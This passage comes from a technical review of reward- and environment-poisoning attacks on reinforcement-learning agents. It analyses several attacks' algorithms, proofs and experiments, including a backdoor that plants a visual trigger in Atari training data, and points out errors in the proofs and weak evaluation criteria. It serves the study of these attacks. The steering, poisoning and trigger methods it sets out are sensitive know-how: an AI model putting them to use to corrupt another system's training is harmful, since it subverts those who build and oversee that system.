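$$\epsilon_1 = \min_h\ \max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1/(2S)}\ \min_{s\in\mathcal C_h,\ a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\big\langle \phi_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-\phi_h(s,a),\ w\big\rangle.$$

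This geometric check uses only the features, so it needs no data. If $\epsilon_1$ is positive, the attacker multiplies the best weights by $S$ to get a steering direction $q_h$, which puts the target action ahead by at least $S\epsilon_1$.

The three-feature version of the earlier single-step task is an example. In state A, the target action has features $(1,0,0)$ and reward 0.2, and the alternative has features $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$ and reward 0.5. In state B, the only action has features $(0,1,0)$ and reward 0.8. The check gives $\epsilon_1 \approx 0.187$, and with two states the steering lead is 0.374. This would make the reward in B −0.267, which is outside the permitted range. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. Here the attacker can fix it by adding 0.267 to all three weights, which raises every reward by 0.267 because each action's features sum to 1. The learner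 then receives 0.668 for the target action in A, 0.294 for the alternative and 0 in B.

In longer episodes an action also affects later rewards, so the attacker has to allow for where each action leads. It assigns each state the value $v_h(s) = \langle\phi_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),q_h\rangle$ and uses the transitions it has observed to estimate the expected value of the next state. That expectation is linear in the features, so the attacker can write its estimate as $\langle\phi_h(s,a),\hat b_h\rangle$. The steering reward is

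$$\tilde r_h(s,a) = \langle\phi_h(s,a),\ q_h-\hat b_h\rangle.$$

If the estimate is right, the immediate reward and the expected later value add up to $\langle\phi_h(s,a),q_h\rangle$, and the target action's value exceeds that of every other action by the intended margin.

The attacker updates $\hat b_h$ after each episode. Once the lead minus the estimation errors exceeds a threshold $\eta_1$ at every step, the attacker certifies Stage 1 and freezes the steering rewards. The learner now faces a fixed environment in which $\pi^\dagger$ is best, so its regret bound limits how many episodes it follows other policies.

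### Stage 2: penalising departures

Steering changes the rewards for target actions, so continuing it forever would require too much tampering. Stage 2 restores those rewards and penalizes only the other actions.

To set the penalties, the attacker uses the clean episodes, those after the freeze in which the learner followed $\pi^\dagger$ throughout. It saw the true rewards before changing them, so it can add up what the target policy really earned from each step onwards. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a term $\lambda$ that pulls the weights towards zero, then gives an estimate $\hat Q_h$ of the target policy's action values. The attacker's upper limit on how much better an alternative could be is

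$$g_h(s,a) = \big[\hat Q_h(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]^+ + \alpha_h\Big(\lVert\phi_h(s,a)\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}+\lVert\phi_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha_h$ sets the confidence level, and $\Gamma_h$ is $\lambda I$ plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over the feature vectors $x$ in the clean data. The length $\lVert x\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top\Gamma_h^{-1}x}$ measures uncertainty and is small if the data contain many feature vectors that point in the same direction as $x$.

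The attacker then looks for penalty weights $u_h$ that exceed this limit by the largest possible margin:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_2 = \max_{\epsilon,\{u_h\}}\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
& \langle\phi_h(s,a),u_h\rangle \ge g_h(s,a)+\epsilon \quad\text{for all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \langle\phi_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),u_h\rangle = 0,\\
& \lVert u_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d,
\end{aligned}
$$

for every state in the certified support. The equality makes the penalty zero for target actions. For every other action, the learner receives the true reward minus $\langle\phi_h(s,a),u_h\rangle$, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

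The learner's estimates still include the Stage 1 rewards, so the attacker also compensates for them. Suppose Stage 1 lasts 1,000 episodes in the single-step task and the learner takes the target action in A 500 times, receiving 0.668 instead of 0.2 each time, for a total excess of 234. If the attacker lowers the reward to 0.1 for the next 2,340 visits, the learner's average for that action returns to 0.2.

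The paper's limit on compensation may be too tight for this. The attacker adds up the excesses and shortfalls in past rewards across all states at a given step, and the total compensation may not exceed the net amount. In B, the learner's reward has been 0.8 too low on each of 500 visits, a shortfall of 400. An excess of 234 in the other state reduces the net error to 166, so total compensation is limited to 166, although correcting both states would take 634.

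If either program gives no positive margin, or Stage 1 doesn't reach its threshold in time, the algorithm returns "Non-attackable". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this shows only that their construction failed with the available data, so another attack might still work.

### The cost bound

Let $T_1$ be the length of Stage 1 in episodes and $T$ the length of the whole run. Theorem 5.1 states that, under the conditions discussed below, the total cost is with probability at least $1-4\delta$ at most

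$$\tilde O\big(HT_1 + B\sqrt{TT_1} + B\,T/\sqrt{T_1}\big), \qquad B = S\,H^{5/2}\,d^{3/2},$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The $HT_1$ term covers Stage 1 and the compensation, because each reward can change by at most 1. The rest comes from a bound on the learner's regret in Stage 2, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume in their equation 75:

$$\mathrm{Regret} \le C\,dH^{3/2}\sqrt T\,\big(1+S_0+\gamma_{\text{tar}}\sqrt T\big).$$

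$S_0$ is the number of off-target steps in Stage 1 and grows like $\sqrt{T_1}$. The attacker's error in estimating the target policy's values, $\gamma_{\text{tar}}$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T_1}$. Multiplying out gives one term that grows like $\sqrt{TT_1}$ and another like $T/\sqrt{T_1}$. Each off-target episode adds at least $\epsilon_2$ to the regret, so the number of such episodes is at most the regret divided by $\epsilon_2$, which the theorem takes to be of order $1/S$. Each of these episodes has at most $H$ penalties, each no larger than $\sqrt d$.

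A longer Stage 1 leaves more false rewards in the learner's memory but gives the attacker better estimates. The two parts are equal when $T_1=\sqrt T$:

$$\sqrt{T\cdot T^{1/2}} = T^{3/4}, \qquad \frac{T}{T^{1/4}} = T^{3/4}.$$

For a million episodes, Stage 1 therefore lasts 1,000 episodes, and each part is about 31,600. If Stage 1 lasts 100 or 10,000 episodes instead, one part falls to 10,000 but the other rises to 100,000. The $HT_1$ term grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the total grows like $T^{3/4}$. The cost per episode then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so the attacker needs a run 16 times as long to halve it.

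The proof contains two algebra errors, neither of which changes this rate. Equation 76 has an extra factor of $\sqrt T$ in one term, which would make the cost grow like $T^{5/4}$, but equation 79 omits it. The proof also treats $S_0$ as order $\sqrt{T_1}$, although its bound on $S_0$ includes a factor of $dH^{5/2}S$. Keeping that factor changes the multiplier of $\sqrt{TT_1}$ from $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S$ to $d^{5/2}H^5S^2$.

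Even the smaller multiplier is 200,000 for environments with ten features, ten steps and 20 states, the size of the artificial ones in the noise experiment. The attack cost can never exceed $HT$, which corresponds to changing every reward by 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls below this maximum only after about $1.6\times10^{17}$ episodes.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's guarantee holds only under conditions that include much of what an attacker would want to know. The table lists these conditions alongside what the proof establishes.

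| Part of the attack | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified support | The learner stays among the states that the attacker has planned for | Such a set exists and the attacker knows it |
| Stage 1 | Once the attacker certifies the lead, $\pi^\dagger$ is best under the frozen rewards and the learner rarely leaves it | Certification takes only about $\sqrt{T_1}$ episodes; the steering rewards stay between 0 and 1 |
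| Stage 2 penalties | A positive $\epsilon_2$ makes $\pi^\dagger$ best under the new rewards, apart from the clipping problem below | $\epsilon_2$ is positive and of order $1/S$ |
| After the switch | Low regret means few off-target episodes and a low total cost | The regret bound in equation 75; a suitable compensation schedule |

The certified support has to include every state the learner could reach by any sequence of actions. The attackability test is less demanding, since it considers only states that $\pi^\dagger$ reaches. An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities may not be able to tell which states are reachable, and so may have to include all states in the support.

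Early certification requires accurate estimates for every action, including those that the steering rewards discourage. Suppose there are ten features and ten steps, and the learner spreads its choices evenly over the features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error at each step after $n$ episodes is about $10/\sqrt n$. The steering lead is at most 1, and the attacker must subtract twice the error for each of up to nine steps, so certification would take more than 32,000 episodes. In a run of a million episodes, Stage 1 lasts only 1,000. A much longer run would leave enough time, but the learner would still have to keep trying actions that the attacker is teaching it to avoid. U2's proof includes a lemma showing that its learners explore enough, while the analysis of this attack assumes sufficient exploration.

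Equation 75 covers the hardest step, the switch between stages. An ordinary regret bound applies to a learner in a fixed environment. Here, the learner enters Stage 2 with a memory full of steering rewards and then receives compensation that changes over time. The bound measures its regret against a third set of rewards that includes neither. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state the bound as an assumption and do not prove that UCRL-VTR satisfies it. U2 avoids the problem by switching only between learners.

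### Penalties in directions without data

The assumption that $\epsilon_2$ is positive appears impossible to meet with the standard confidence bound. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Both it and the clipping problem below are inferred from the proof in the paper's July 2026 text.

The attack is difficult because the clean data contain no information about the directions in which the attacker must place the penalty. In a clean episode the learner takes only target actions, so the data contain only the features of those actions. The penalty on every target action is zero, so the penalty weights must be orthogonal to those features.

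In the single-step task, the two target actions reveal the first and second reward weights but not the third. The true third weight is 0.5, which gives the alternative action a reward of 0.5. If the weight were 1.5, that reward would be 0.7, but every clean episode would look the same. The penalty can use only the third weight, and the limit of $\sqrt3$ on its length makes the largest possible penalty $0.2\times\sqrt3\approx0.346$. That is enough if the alternative's reward is 0.5, which is 0.3 more than the target action's, but not if it is 0.7.

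The general argument takes two lines. Because $u_h$ is orthogonal to all the clean data, $\Gamma_hu_h=\lambda u_h$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\langle\phi_h(s,a),u_h\rangle \le \sqrt{\lambda d}\,\lVert\phi_h(s,a)\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}.$$

The program requires the left-hand side to be at least $\alpha_h\lVert\phi_h(s,a)\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}+\epsilon$, so

$$\epsilon \le \big(\sqrt{\lambda d}-\alpha_h\big)\,\lVert\phi_h(s,a)\rVert_{\Gamma_h^{-1}}.$$

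The paper gives only the order of magnitude of $\alpha_h$. The standard value for ridge regression is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the maximum length of the unknown weight vector, plus a noise term. At the last step, the unknown weights are the reward weights, whose length can be up to $\sqrt d$. So $\alpha_h$ is at least $\sqrt{\lambda d}$, and the margin cannot be positive however long Stage 1 lasts. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it affects both terms in the same way.

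In the single-step task, ridge regression sets the third weight to zero, so it estimates the alternative's reward as 0.4 at best. The estimated gap is 0.2, the uncertainty adds at least 0.346, and the largest possible penalty is also 0.346. The program's margin is therefore at most −0.2, and the algorithm returns "Non-attackable", although the attackability test classifies the task as attackable, with $\epsilon^*\approx0.105$.

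The theorem also requires "sufficient excitation", meaning that the data cover enough directions, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. If the clean episodes covered all $d$ directions, no direction would be left for the penalty and $u_h$ would have to be zero. If they cover only the directions that target actions use, the uncertainty about the others never shrinks. This argument might not apply to an attacker with a much tighter limit on the length of the unknown weights, but the theorem doesn't provide such a limit.

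A revised attack might avoid the problem by using the true rewards for non-target actions, which the attacker sees whenever the learner tries them in Stage 1 but the Stage 2 regression leaves out. In the single-step task, if each reward is 0 or 1, about 460 observations of the alternative would bring two standard errors below 0.046, the amount by which the largest penalty exceeds the true gap.

The attacker could also set the alternative's reward to 0.095, as the white-box attack does, instead of subtracting from it. This works whatever the alternative's true reward is. In longer episodes, the attacker would still need to learn where each alternative leads. Either change would need a new proof that the learner strays often enough to provide the data but not so often that the attack requires too much tampering.

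### Rewards that cannot fall below zero

The other problem is a mistake about clipping in the paper's proof of Proposition C.17, which states that $\epsilon_2$ is a true margin under the Stage 2 rewards. Clipping moves any reward outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range. It can only raise the reward for a non-target action, not lower it as the proof claims. True rewards are at most 1 and penalties are positive, so a penalised reward can fall below 0 but never exceed 1. For instance, a reward of 0.2 with a penalty of 0.5 comes to −0.3, which clipping raises to 0. Proposition C.22 bounds the attack cost using the correct fact that clipping makes the penalty smaller.

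Clipping can reverse the result of the attack. Suppose that in a two-step episode, the target action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state where the target policy earns 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The alternative gives 0.2 and leads to a state where the target policy earns 0.6, for a total of 0.8. A penalty of 0.5 should reduce the alternative's total to 0.3, leaving the target action ahead by 0.1. But clipping raises the alternative's first-step reward from −0.3 to 0, so its total is 0.6 and it stays ahead by 0.2. A no-regret learner would keep choosing the alternative, and the attacker would keep applying the penalty.

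This could happen often, because the program maximizes the margin, which tends to produce large penalties. With ten features, a single penalty can reach 3.16, more than three times the largest possible reward.

A white-box attacker could solve the two-step case by also lowering the 0.6, since only the alternative leads to that state. Stage 2 can't do this because it protects the target rewards in every certified state, including states the target policy never visits. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that attacks that change only the rewards cannot guarantee success when rewards are bounded.

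This error is easier to repair. The attacker could require that no penalty exceed the true reward, so that clipping never occurs, and the rest of the argument for the margin would hold. But the program would then fail in more environments, and the attacker would need to know the rewards for non-target actions, which are not in the clean data.

### The simpler attack in the code

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write that their theory is hard to implement exactly, and the version they programmed differs from the theorem's at almost every step.

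| | Theorem | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Known to the attacker | Estimated from data |
| Stage 1 rewards | Steering rewards from the geometric check | Light changes that depend on how far the learner's policy is from the target |
| End of Stage 1 | After $T_1$ episodes, if certification succeeds | At step 5,000 |
| Estimation | Ridge regression with confidence bounds | Parameter fitting, for example by ridge regression |
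| Off-target rewards in Stage 2 | True reward minus a penalty | A replacement reward, whenever the learner disagrees with $\pi^\dagger$ |
| Learner | UCRL-VTR | LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB |

The description of the implementation mentions neither a certification test nor compensation, and the implementation is closer to the plug-in attack discussed earlier. Some of its shortcuts may help the attack. Replacing rewards, for instance, avoids part of the problem with missing data. Estimating the features makes the attack harder, because the attackability test is very sensitive to errors in them. Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover the implementation, and a successful run would not show that the theorem's conditions hold.

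### Linear features for simulated robots

The main experiments use four standard test environments: MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright; Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot; and FrozenLake, a grid of 64 squares. The first three have continuous states and no obvious linear description, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL (contrastive representation learning), a 2022 method that trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The networks can be as complex as needed, because only the last step, from features to rewards and transitions, has to be linear.

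The experiments also needed target policies, which came from training an agent on altered rewards. The target policy runs backwards in Half-Cheetah, climbs the opposite hill in MountainCar, and holds the pole sideways at 90 degrees in Pendulum.

CTRL's results vary from run to run, so the attackability test can label the same robot "vulnerable" after one run and "robust" after another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used this variation to get examples of both labels, repeating CTRL with early stopping and hand-tuned settings until they had enough. The labels therefore describe learned representations of Half-Cheetah, not the robot itself. The researchers acknowledge that guarantees may not carry over to the original environment, but they conclude that the test predicts attack success there.

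This way of collecting examples could also affect the comparison. If the runs labelled robust tended to be those that CTRL stopped early, their features might be worse, and a learner with poor features might fail to learn the target policy for reasons unrelated to the test. The paper reports no comparison of feature quality between the two groups.

One experiment tracked 20 trials for each label, vulnerable and robust, for up to 20,000 episodes. In environments labelled vulnerable, the total change to the rewards levelled off and the learner's policy moved towards the target. In those labelled robust, the total kept rising at a steady or increasing rate and the policy stayed far from the target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues discuss these curves without separating the black-box attack from the white-box one.

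They measured the distance between policies by comparing the weights of two neural networks. A distance near zero means the policies are nearly the same, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean they behave differently, because networks with very different weights can behave identically.

### How well the test predicts the outcome

The paper's main figures come from another experiment, with 100 learned representations per label for each environment. According to Appendix D.6, these attacks used the white-box algorithm, so the figures measure how well the attackability test predicts the outcome when the attacker has the learned features, reward weights and transition model. The paper gives no success rates for the black-box pipeline.

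The table shows how often the result matched the label. M1 concerns the growth of the attack cost and M2 the learner's final behaviour.

| Environment | Vulnerable, M1 | Vulnerable, M2 | Robust, M1 | Robust, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

In MountainCar, the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 98 per cent of the cases labelled vulnerable and 12 per cent of those labelled robust. The latter figure is consistent with the theory, which allows heavy poisoning to succeed in robust environments.

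For M1, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues fit a straight line to the total attack cost over the first 500 episodes and extend it to the end. They count the cost as sublinear if it lies below the line on average. This test detects a slowdown, which is not enough to establish sublinear growth. If the attack cost were 1 per episode at first and 0.5 per episode from then on, the total would pass the test but still grow in proportion to time. The test can also reject an attack whose total cost stops growing, if the cost starts low. This would happen if the cost were 0.1 per episode for the first 500 episodes, 0.5 until episode 10,000 and zero afterwards. A better check would compare the cost per episode late in training across runs of several lengths.

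M2 measures whether the learner shows the intended behaviour overall. Half-Cheetah's average speed must be negative, MountainCar's average position must be to the left of the start, and Pendulum's average angle must be within 5 degrees of 90. These are sensible signs of success, but they are weaker than the theorem's requirement that the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but $o(T)$ episodes. For example, Half-Cheetah passes if it moves backwards slowly, even if the target policy makes it run. FrozenLake has the loosest criterion, since the attack succeeds whenever the agent fails to reach the goal, even if the agent has simply learned a poor policy.

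The results for the robust label are also limited because the white-box attack takes its false rewards from the same program that produces the label. When the program finds no rewards that favour the target policy, an attack based on its output is likely to fail. The theorem is much stronger. It states that no attack that changes the rewards only slightly can succeed against every no-regret learner, and testing this would require attacks designed without the program. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues implemented one such attack as a baseline, from Xu and Singh (2025), *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but their tables contain no results for it.

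## Black-box attacks judged by experiment

The black-box attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues has a conditional theorem. Most black-box attacks on deep reinforcement learning, where the learner uses neural networks, have no bound on how much tampering they require, so the evidence for them is experimental. In these attacks, the attacker usually estimates only what it needs for its next move, such as the value of the learner's current policy, rather than the full environment.

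### Predicting the learner's next update

Sun and colleagues designed VA2C-P for policy-gradient learners, which adjust the weights of a policy network directly to increase expected reward. The attacker doesn't know the environment and can't try actions in it. It sees each batch of the learner's experience and can alter the batch before the learner uses it.

The attacker uses these batches to train a value network, the adversarial critic, which estimates the true value of the learner's current policy. It also keeps an imitating policy as a stand-in for the learner's. A white-box attacker copies the learner's weights, while a black-box attacker trains a separate network on the same batches. Even the black-box attacker must know the learner's algorithm, because it runs that algorithm to predict the next update.

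The attacker may poison only a set number of batches and may change each one only up to a cap. It handles each batch as follows:

1. It updates the critic and computes the policy that the learner would reach from the clean batch.
2. It searches for the alteration within the cap that makes the next policy worst. For complicated learners it nudges each reward in turn and reruns the update to see the effect. A batch of 80 records, the size that some of the tested learners used, needs 80 trial updates for each step of the search.
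3. It measures how far the poisoned policy would differ from the clean one, and sends the poisoned batch only if the difference is large compared with those in earlier batches.

If the attacker can poison 300 of 1,000 batches, the cut-off starts at the top 30 per cent. If it has poisoned only 100 by the halfway point, it can poison 200 of the remaining 500, so the cut-off loosens to the top 40 per cent.

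Sun and colleagues support the timing rule with a theorem about weak alterations. Suppose an alteration is too small to change the next policy by more than $\eta$ in any state, measured by total variation distance. It can then lower the policy's expected return by at most

$$\frac{4\eta^2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\eta A_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the value of an action and the value of the policy in the same state. (The second term here is a slightly looser version of theirs.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in their experiments, the limit is about $6A_{\max}$ for $\eta = 0.01$ and about $416A_{\max}$ for $\eta = 0.1$. The theorem limits the harm from weak poisoning but doesn't show that stronger poisoning will work.

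In step 2, the attacker considers only the next policy because it can't see future batches. Sun and colleagues prove that this greedy approach never exceeds the cap. For deterministic environments, they also give a condition that the greedy choices must meet to be optimal over all of training, but an attacker can check it only afterward.

### What the VA2C-P tests measure

Sun and colleagues attacked four learning algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) in five standard environments, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated robot run. They averaged the results over ten random seeds and presented them mainly as learning curves.

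In most of the tests, the attacker tried to lower the learner's reward. VA2C-P lowered it more than random changes to randomly chosen batches did. In almost all cases it also beat a version that made the same kind of changes at random times, so the timing rule helps. Random poisoning sometimes raised the reward. Making a poor action look attractive can lead the agent into a better part of the environment, which an attacker who ignores long-term consequences won't foresee. The black-box variant still lowered the reward, though by less than the white-box one.

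In two tests, on CartPole (the pole-balancing task) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), the target policy was to go right in every state. VA2C-P led the learners to choose the target action, whereas the baseline mostly failed even with much larger changes. The baseline shifts each state slightly so that the policy favours the target action. Its inventors used it against deep Q-networks, which pick the action with the highest value. A policy-gradient learner picks actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, so if the baseline raises the target action's probability to 51 per cent, the learner still chooses other actions 49 per cent of the time. VA2C-P therefore beat a method that was ill-suited to these learners. The target policy was also simple, because a learner can follow it without telling states apart.

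The targeted version hardly counts as estimation-then-attack. The attacker looks for the change that moves the predicted next policy closest to $\pi^\dagger$, and it can calculate that distance without knowing any state values. It needs the critic only when it aims to lower the reward, because it must then find out which behaviour is bad.

The limits on the attacker also differ from the attack cost in the theorems. For rewards, the limit is a cap on the root-mean-square change in a batch. An attacker who poisons 30 per cent of batches with a cap of 0.5 can change rewards by up to 0.15 per step on average throughout training, so the total change may grow in proportion to time. The tests show that VA2C-P works under such limits, but not that its attack cost per step shrinks towards zero.

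### Inferring the learner and the environment together

In Xu and colleagues' double-black-box attack, the attacker changes settings of the training environment, such as the height of the ground or the strength of the wind. The attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, the rewards, the transition probabilities or how the settings affect them, but it sees the learner's states and actions and has examples of the behaviour it wants.

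The attacker trains an encoder, a network that compresses a trajectory into a vector $z$. Two further networks use $z$ to predict the learner's next action and the environment's next state. The attacker computes $z$ from one trajectory and tests the predictions on another from the same stage of training, so $z$ has to capture what the two trajectories share, which is the policy and the environment.

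A second reinforcement learning agent then chooses the changes. At each stage $i$ it tries to keep this cost low:

$$c_i = (1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{z_i\cdot z^*}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z^*\rVert}\right)+\omega\,\frac{\lVert e_i-e_0\rVert}{\lVert e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\rVert}.$$

The first part compares the learner's current vector $z_i$ with the vector $z^*$ for the desired behaviour. The second part measures how far the settings $e_i$ have moved from their original values $e_0$, relative to a limit. The weight $\omega$ balances the two.

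Each of the attacking agent's training episodes resets the environment and runs a new attack. In a grid world, training took 300 episodes to converge with $\omega = 0.1$ and 800 with $\omega = 0.5$. An attacker therefore needs hundreds of these episodes in the real environment or a good copy of it. The term "double-black-box" describes only what the attacker knows at the start, not this access. U2, with its exploring learners, has a similar requirement.

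The grid world represents rugged terrain, and the target policy follows the border instead of the shortest path. Against a Q-learning agent, the attack's success rate was comparable to that of a white-box attack whose designer knew the environment. Inferring the hidden information increased the attack's training time from about 19 hours to 23.

The changes to the terrain were large. When the attack reached full success, the settings had moved an average distance of 21.6 with $\omega = 0$ and 16.1 with $\omega = 0.5$. Xu and colleagues also give these results as 54 and 40 per cent, which they describe as the share of settings that the attacker altered. But every percentage in their table equals the distance divided by about 40, so the percentages more likely represent distances relative to the largest permitted change. If so, the attack used at least 40 per cent of the permitted change, even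 though it was designed to change as little as possible.

In LunarLander the attacker controlled the wind and aimed to make the spacecraft hover near the right-hand flag instead of landing. It adjusted the wind every 80 episodes. A deep Q-network reached almost 100 per cent similarity to the behaviour the attacker wanted within two adjustments, and PPO passed 90 per cent within three.

Xu and colleagues count more than 90 per cent similarity as success, but they measure it between vectors produced by the attacker's own encoder, and the attacking agent was trained to increase this same number. The score therefore omits any part of the behaviour that the encoder fails to capture. The paper also illustrates the desired trajectories and reports that the learners followed them in the unmodified environment, which is better evidence. A count of how often the spacecraft hovered for the required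 1,000 steps would show directly whether the attack worked.

Li and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues offer no workable way to change an environment's settings. Anyone with access to a simulator can edit its wind setting, but an outsider would find it much harder to change the physics of a real training site.

### Sampled gradients instead of a model

Li and colleagues' own attacker, who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the learner's algorithm, looks for false rewards $\bar r$, replacement probabilities $\delta$ and false action values $\bar Q$ that solve

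$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\bar r,\,\delta,\,\bar Q}\quad & \frac12\sum_{s,a}\big(\bar r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big)^2+\frac{\rho_\delta}{2}\sum_{s,a}\delta(s,a)^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \bar Q(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_\delta(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s')),\\
& \bar Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge\bar Q(s,a)+\epsilon\quad\text{for all }a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\delta(s,a)$ is the chance that the attacker replaces the recorded next state with a random reachable one, and $\bar P_\delta$ is the resulting transition probability. The equality is the Bellman equation, which links an action's value to its reward and to the value of the next state. The inequality requires the target action's value to exceed the other actions' values by at least $\epsilon$.

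Li and colleagues first replace the inequality with a penalty. Whenever the target action's lead over another action falls below $\epsilon$, the objective rises by $\rho/2$ times the square of the shortfall. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example may change only the reward for "go" and wants a lead of 0.1. This requires a deduction of 0.365, but minimising the penalised objective gives a deduction of only $0.365\rho/(1+\rho)$. With a weight of $\rho = 1$, the deduction is 0.183, less than the 0.265 needed to bring the target action level, so the attack fails. With a weight of 9, it is 0.329, and the target action leads by 0.064. The algorithm therefore raises the weight as it runs.

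Treating the Bellman equation in the same way would cause the double-sampling problem. The penalty would be the square of

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\big],$$

and the attacker doesn't know the expected value inside it. It sees one next state at a time. If it uses that state's value instead, the squared error comes out too large on average, by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. In the two-state example, "go" leads equally often to X, worth 5.413, and Y, worth 5.872. Even when the false reward is exactly right, each sample misses by 0.207 in one direction or the other, so the average squared error is 0.043 instead of zero. The attacker could reduce this spurious error by making X and Y look equally valuable, and gradient descent would push the values that way.

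Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, because the product of their errors equals, on average, the square of the true error. A simulator can provide both samples by returning to an earlier state, but a live environment usually can't.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem with a bilevel formulation, in which one optimisation contains another. Once the attacker has chosen $\bar Q$ and $\delta$, the Bellman equation determines the false reward:

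$$\bar r(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\big].$$

This has no squared term, so estimates from single samples are correct on average. Suppose the attacker wants "go" to be worth 5.313, which is 0.1 less than "stay". A visit that ends in X gives an estimate of 0.441 for the false reward, and one that ends in Y gives 0.028. Their average is 0.235, which is the true reward of 0.6 minus the deduction of 0.365. The attacker keeps such a running estimate for each state and action and uses it to adjust $\bar Q$ and $\delta$ in the outer problem.

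The attacker no longer needs a table of transition probabilities, but it needs just as much data. If it knows the values of X and Y, a plain average over 30 visits to "go" has a standard error of 0.038. Using the same visits to estimate how often "go" leads to Y, and then calculating the deduction, gives the same standard error.

### The maze test

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in one maze. The reward is −1 for each move, −5 for undesirable squares and 10 for reaching the goal. A move fails with probability 0.7 and leaves the agent where it was. Without interference, the agent moves right at the start. The attacker wanted it to move down, through the undesirable squares. Under attack, the agent learned to prefer moving down by the intended margin of 1, averaged over five runs.

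This test favours the attacker, because at each iteration the environment supplied one record for every state and action, so the attacker never lacked data about actions the learner avoided. Li and colleagues do not compare the attack with any other method. They describe the learner's algorithm as "flexible" but test only one algorithm.

The objective also counts each state-action pair once, however often the agent visits it. The attacker in the maze raised the reward for moving down, the target action, and lowered the reward for moving right, so the total amount by which it changes rewards grows in proportion to time.

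U2 has an explicit stopping condition and a proof, although Li and colleagues call it heuristic and say that it is hard to decide when its attacker should stop exploring. They leave the convergence of their own algorithm to future work.

### Training against a substitute learner

An attacker who doesn't know the learner can train a substitute, design the attack against it, and then use the attack on the real learner. The substitute doesn't make up for not knowing the environment. TEPA (Transferable Environment Poisoning Attack), the 2021 method that Xu and colleagues used as their white-box baseline, requires full knowledge of the environment. The attacker trains the attack on a known learner and can then apply it to learners that use other algorithms.

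Xu and colleagues also tested this kind of transfer with their double-black-box attack. In the grid world, an attack trained against Q-learning made Q-learning and Sarsa agents adopt the target policy within 500 episodes. A Monte Carlo learner, which updates only at the end of each episode, had reached 80 per cent by then. In LunarLander, an attack trained on a deep Q-network worked on PPO within three adjustments and on vanilla policy gradient within ten.

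*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack that failed to transfer. The attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels of Atari game screens during training so that the agent later misbehaves in one chosen situation. To do this, the attacker calculates which direction the agent's weights must move to produce the misbehaviour, then alters the screens so that ordinary training pushes the weights that way. The attack requires the agent's current weights.

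With access to the weights, Foley and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the training data for Breakout, a game with four actions, so that a faint pattern of vertical lines would trigger a chosen action. When the pattern appeared, the agents took that action between 97 and 99.5 per cent of the time.

They then calculated the changes on a separate agent and altered all of the victim's training data, aiming for a different action in each of four cases. The probability of the intended action was zero in every case. If each agent had settled on one of the four actions at random, all four would have missed their targets about 32 per cent of the time, so the result is consistent with the poison having no useful effect.

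Foley and colleagues suggest that the two agents may have been at different stages of training and probably started from different random weights, but they did not test either explanation. As a remedy, they propose calculating the changes on many substitute agents at once, so that the poison doesn't depend on the details of one.

The results probably also differ from Xu and colleagues' because the attackers change different things. Xu and colleagues' attacker changes wind and terrain, which affect which policy earns the most reward, and any competent learner searches for that policy. Foley and colleagues' attacker leaves the rewards and transitions alone and relies on how one particular network responds to small changes in its input. Successful transfer of the first kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that the second kind will transfer. The black-box version of VA2C-P falls between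 the two, because its attacker can change the rewards but calculates the changes on a substitute network.

### Whether later attacks estimate an environment

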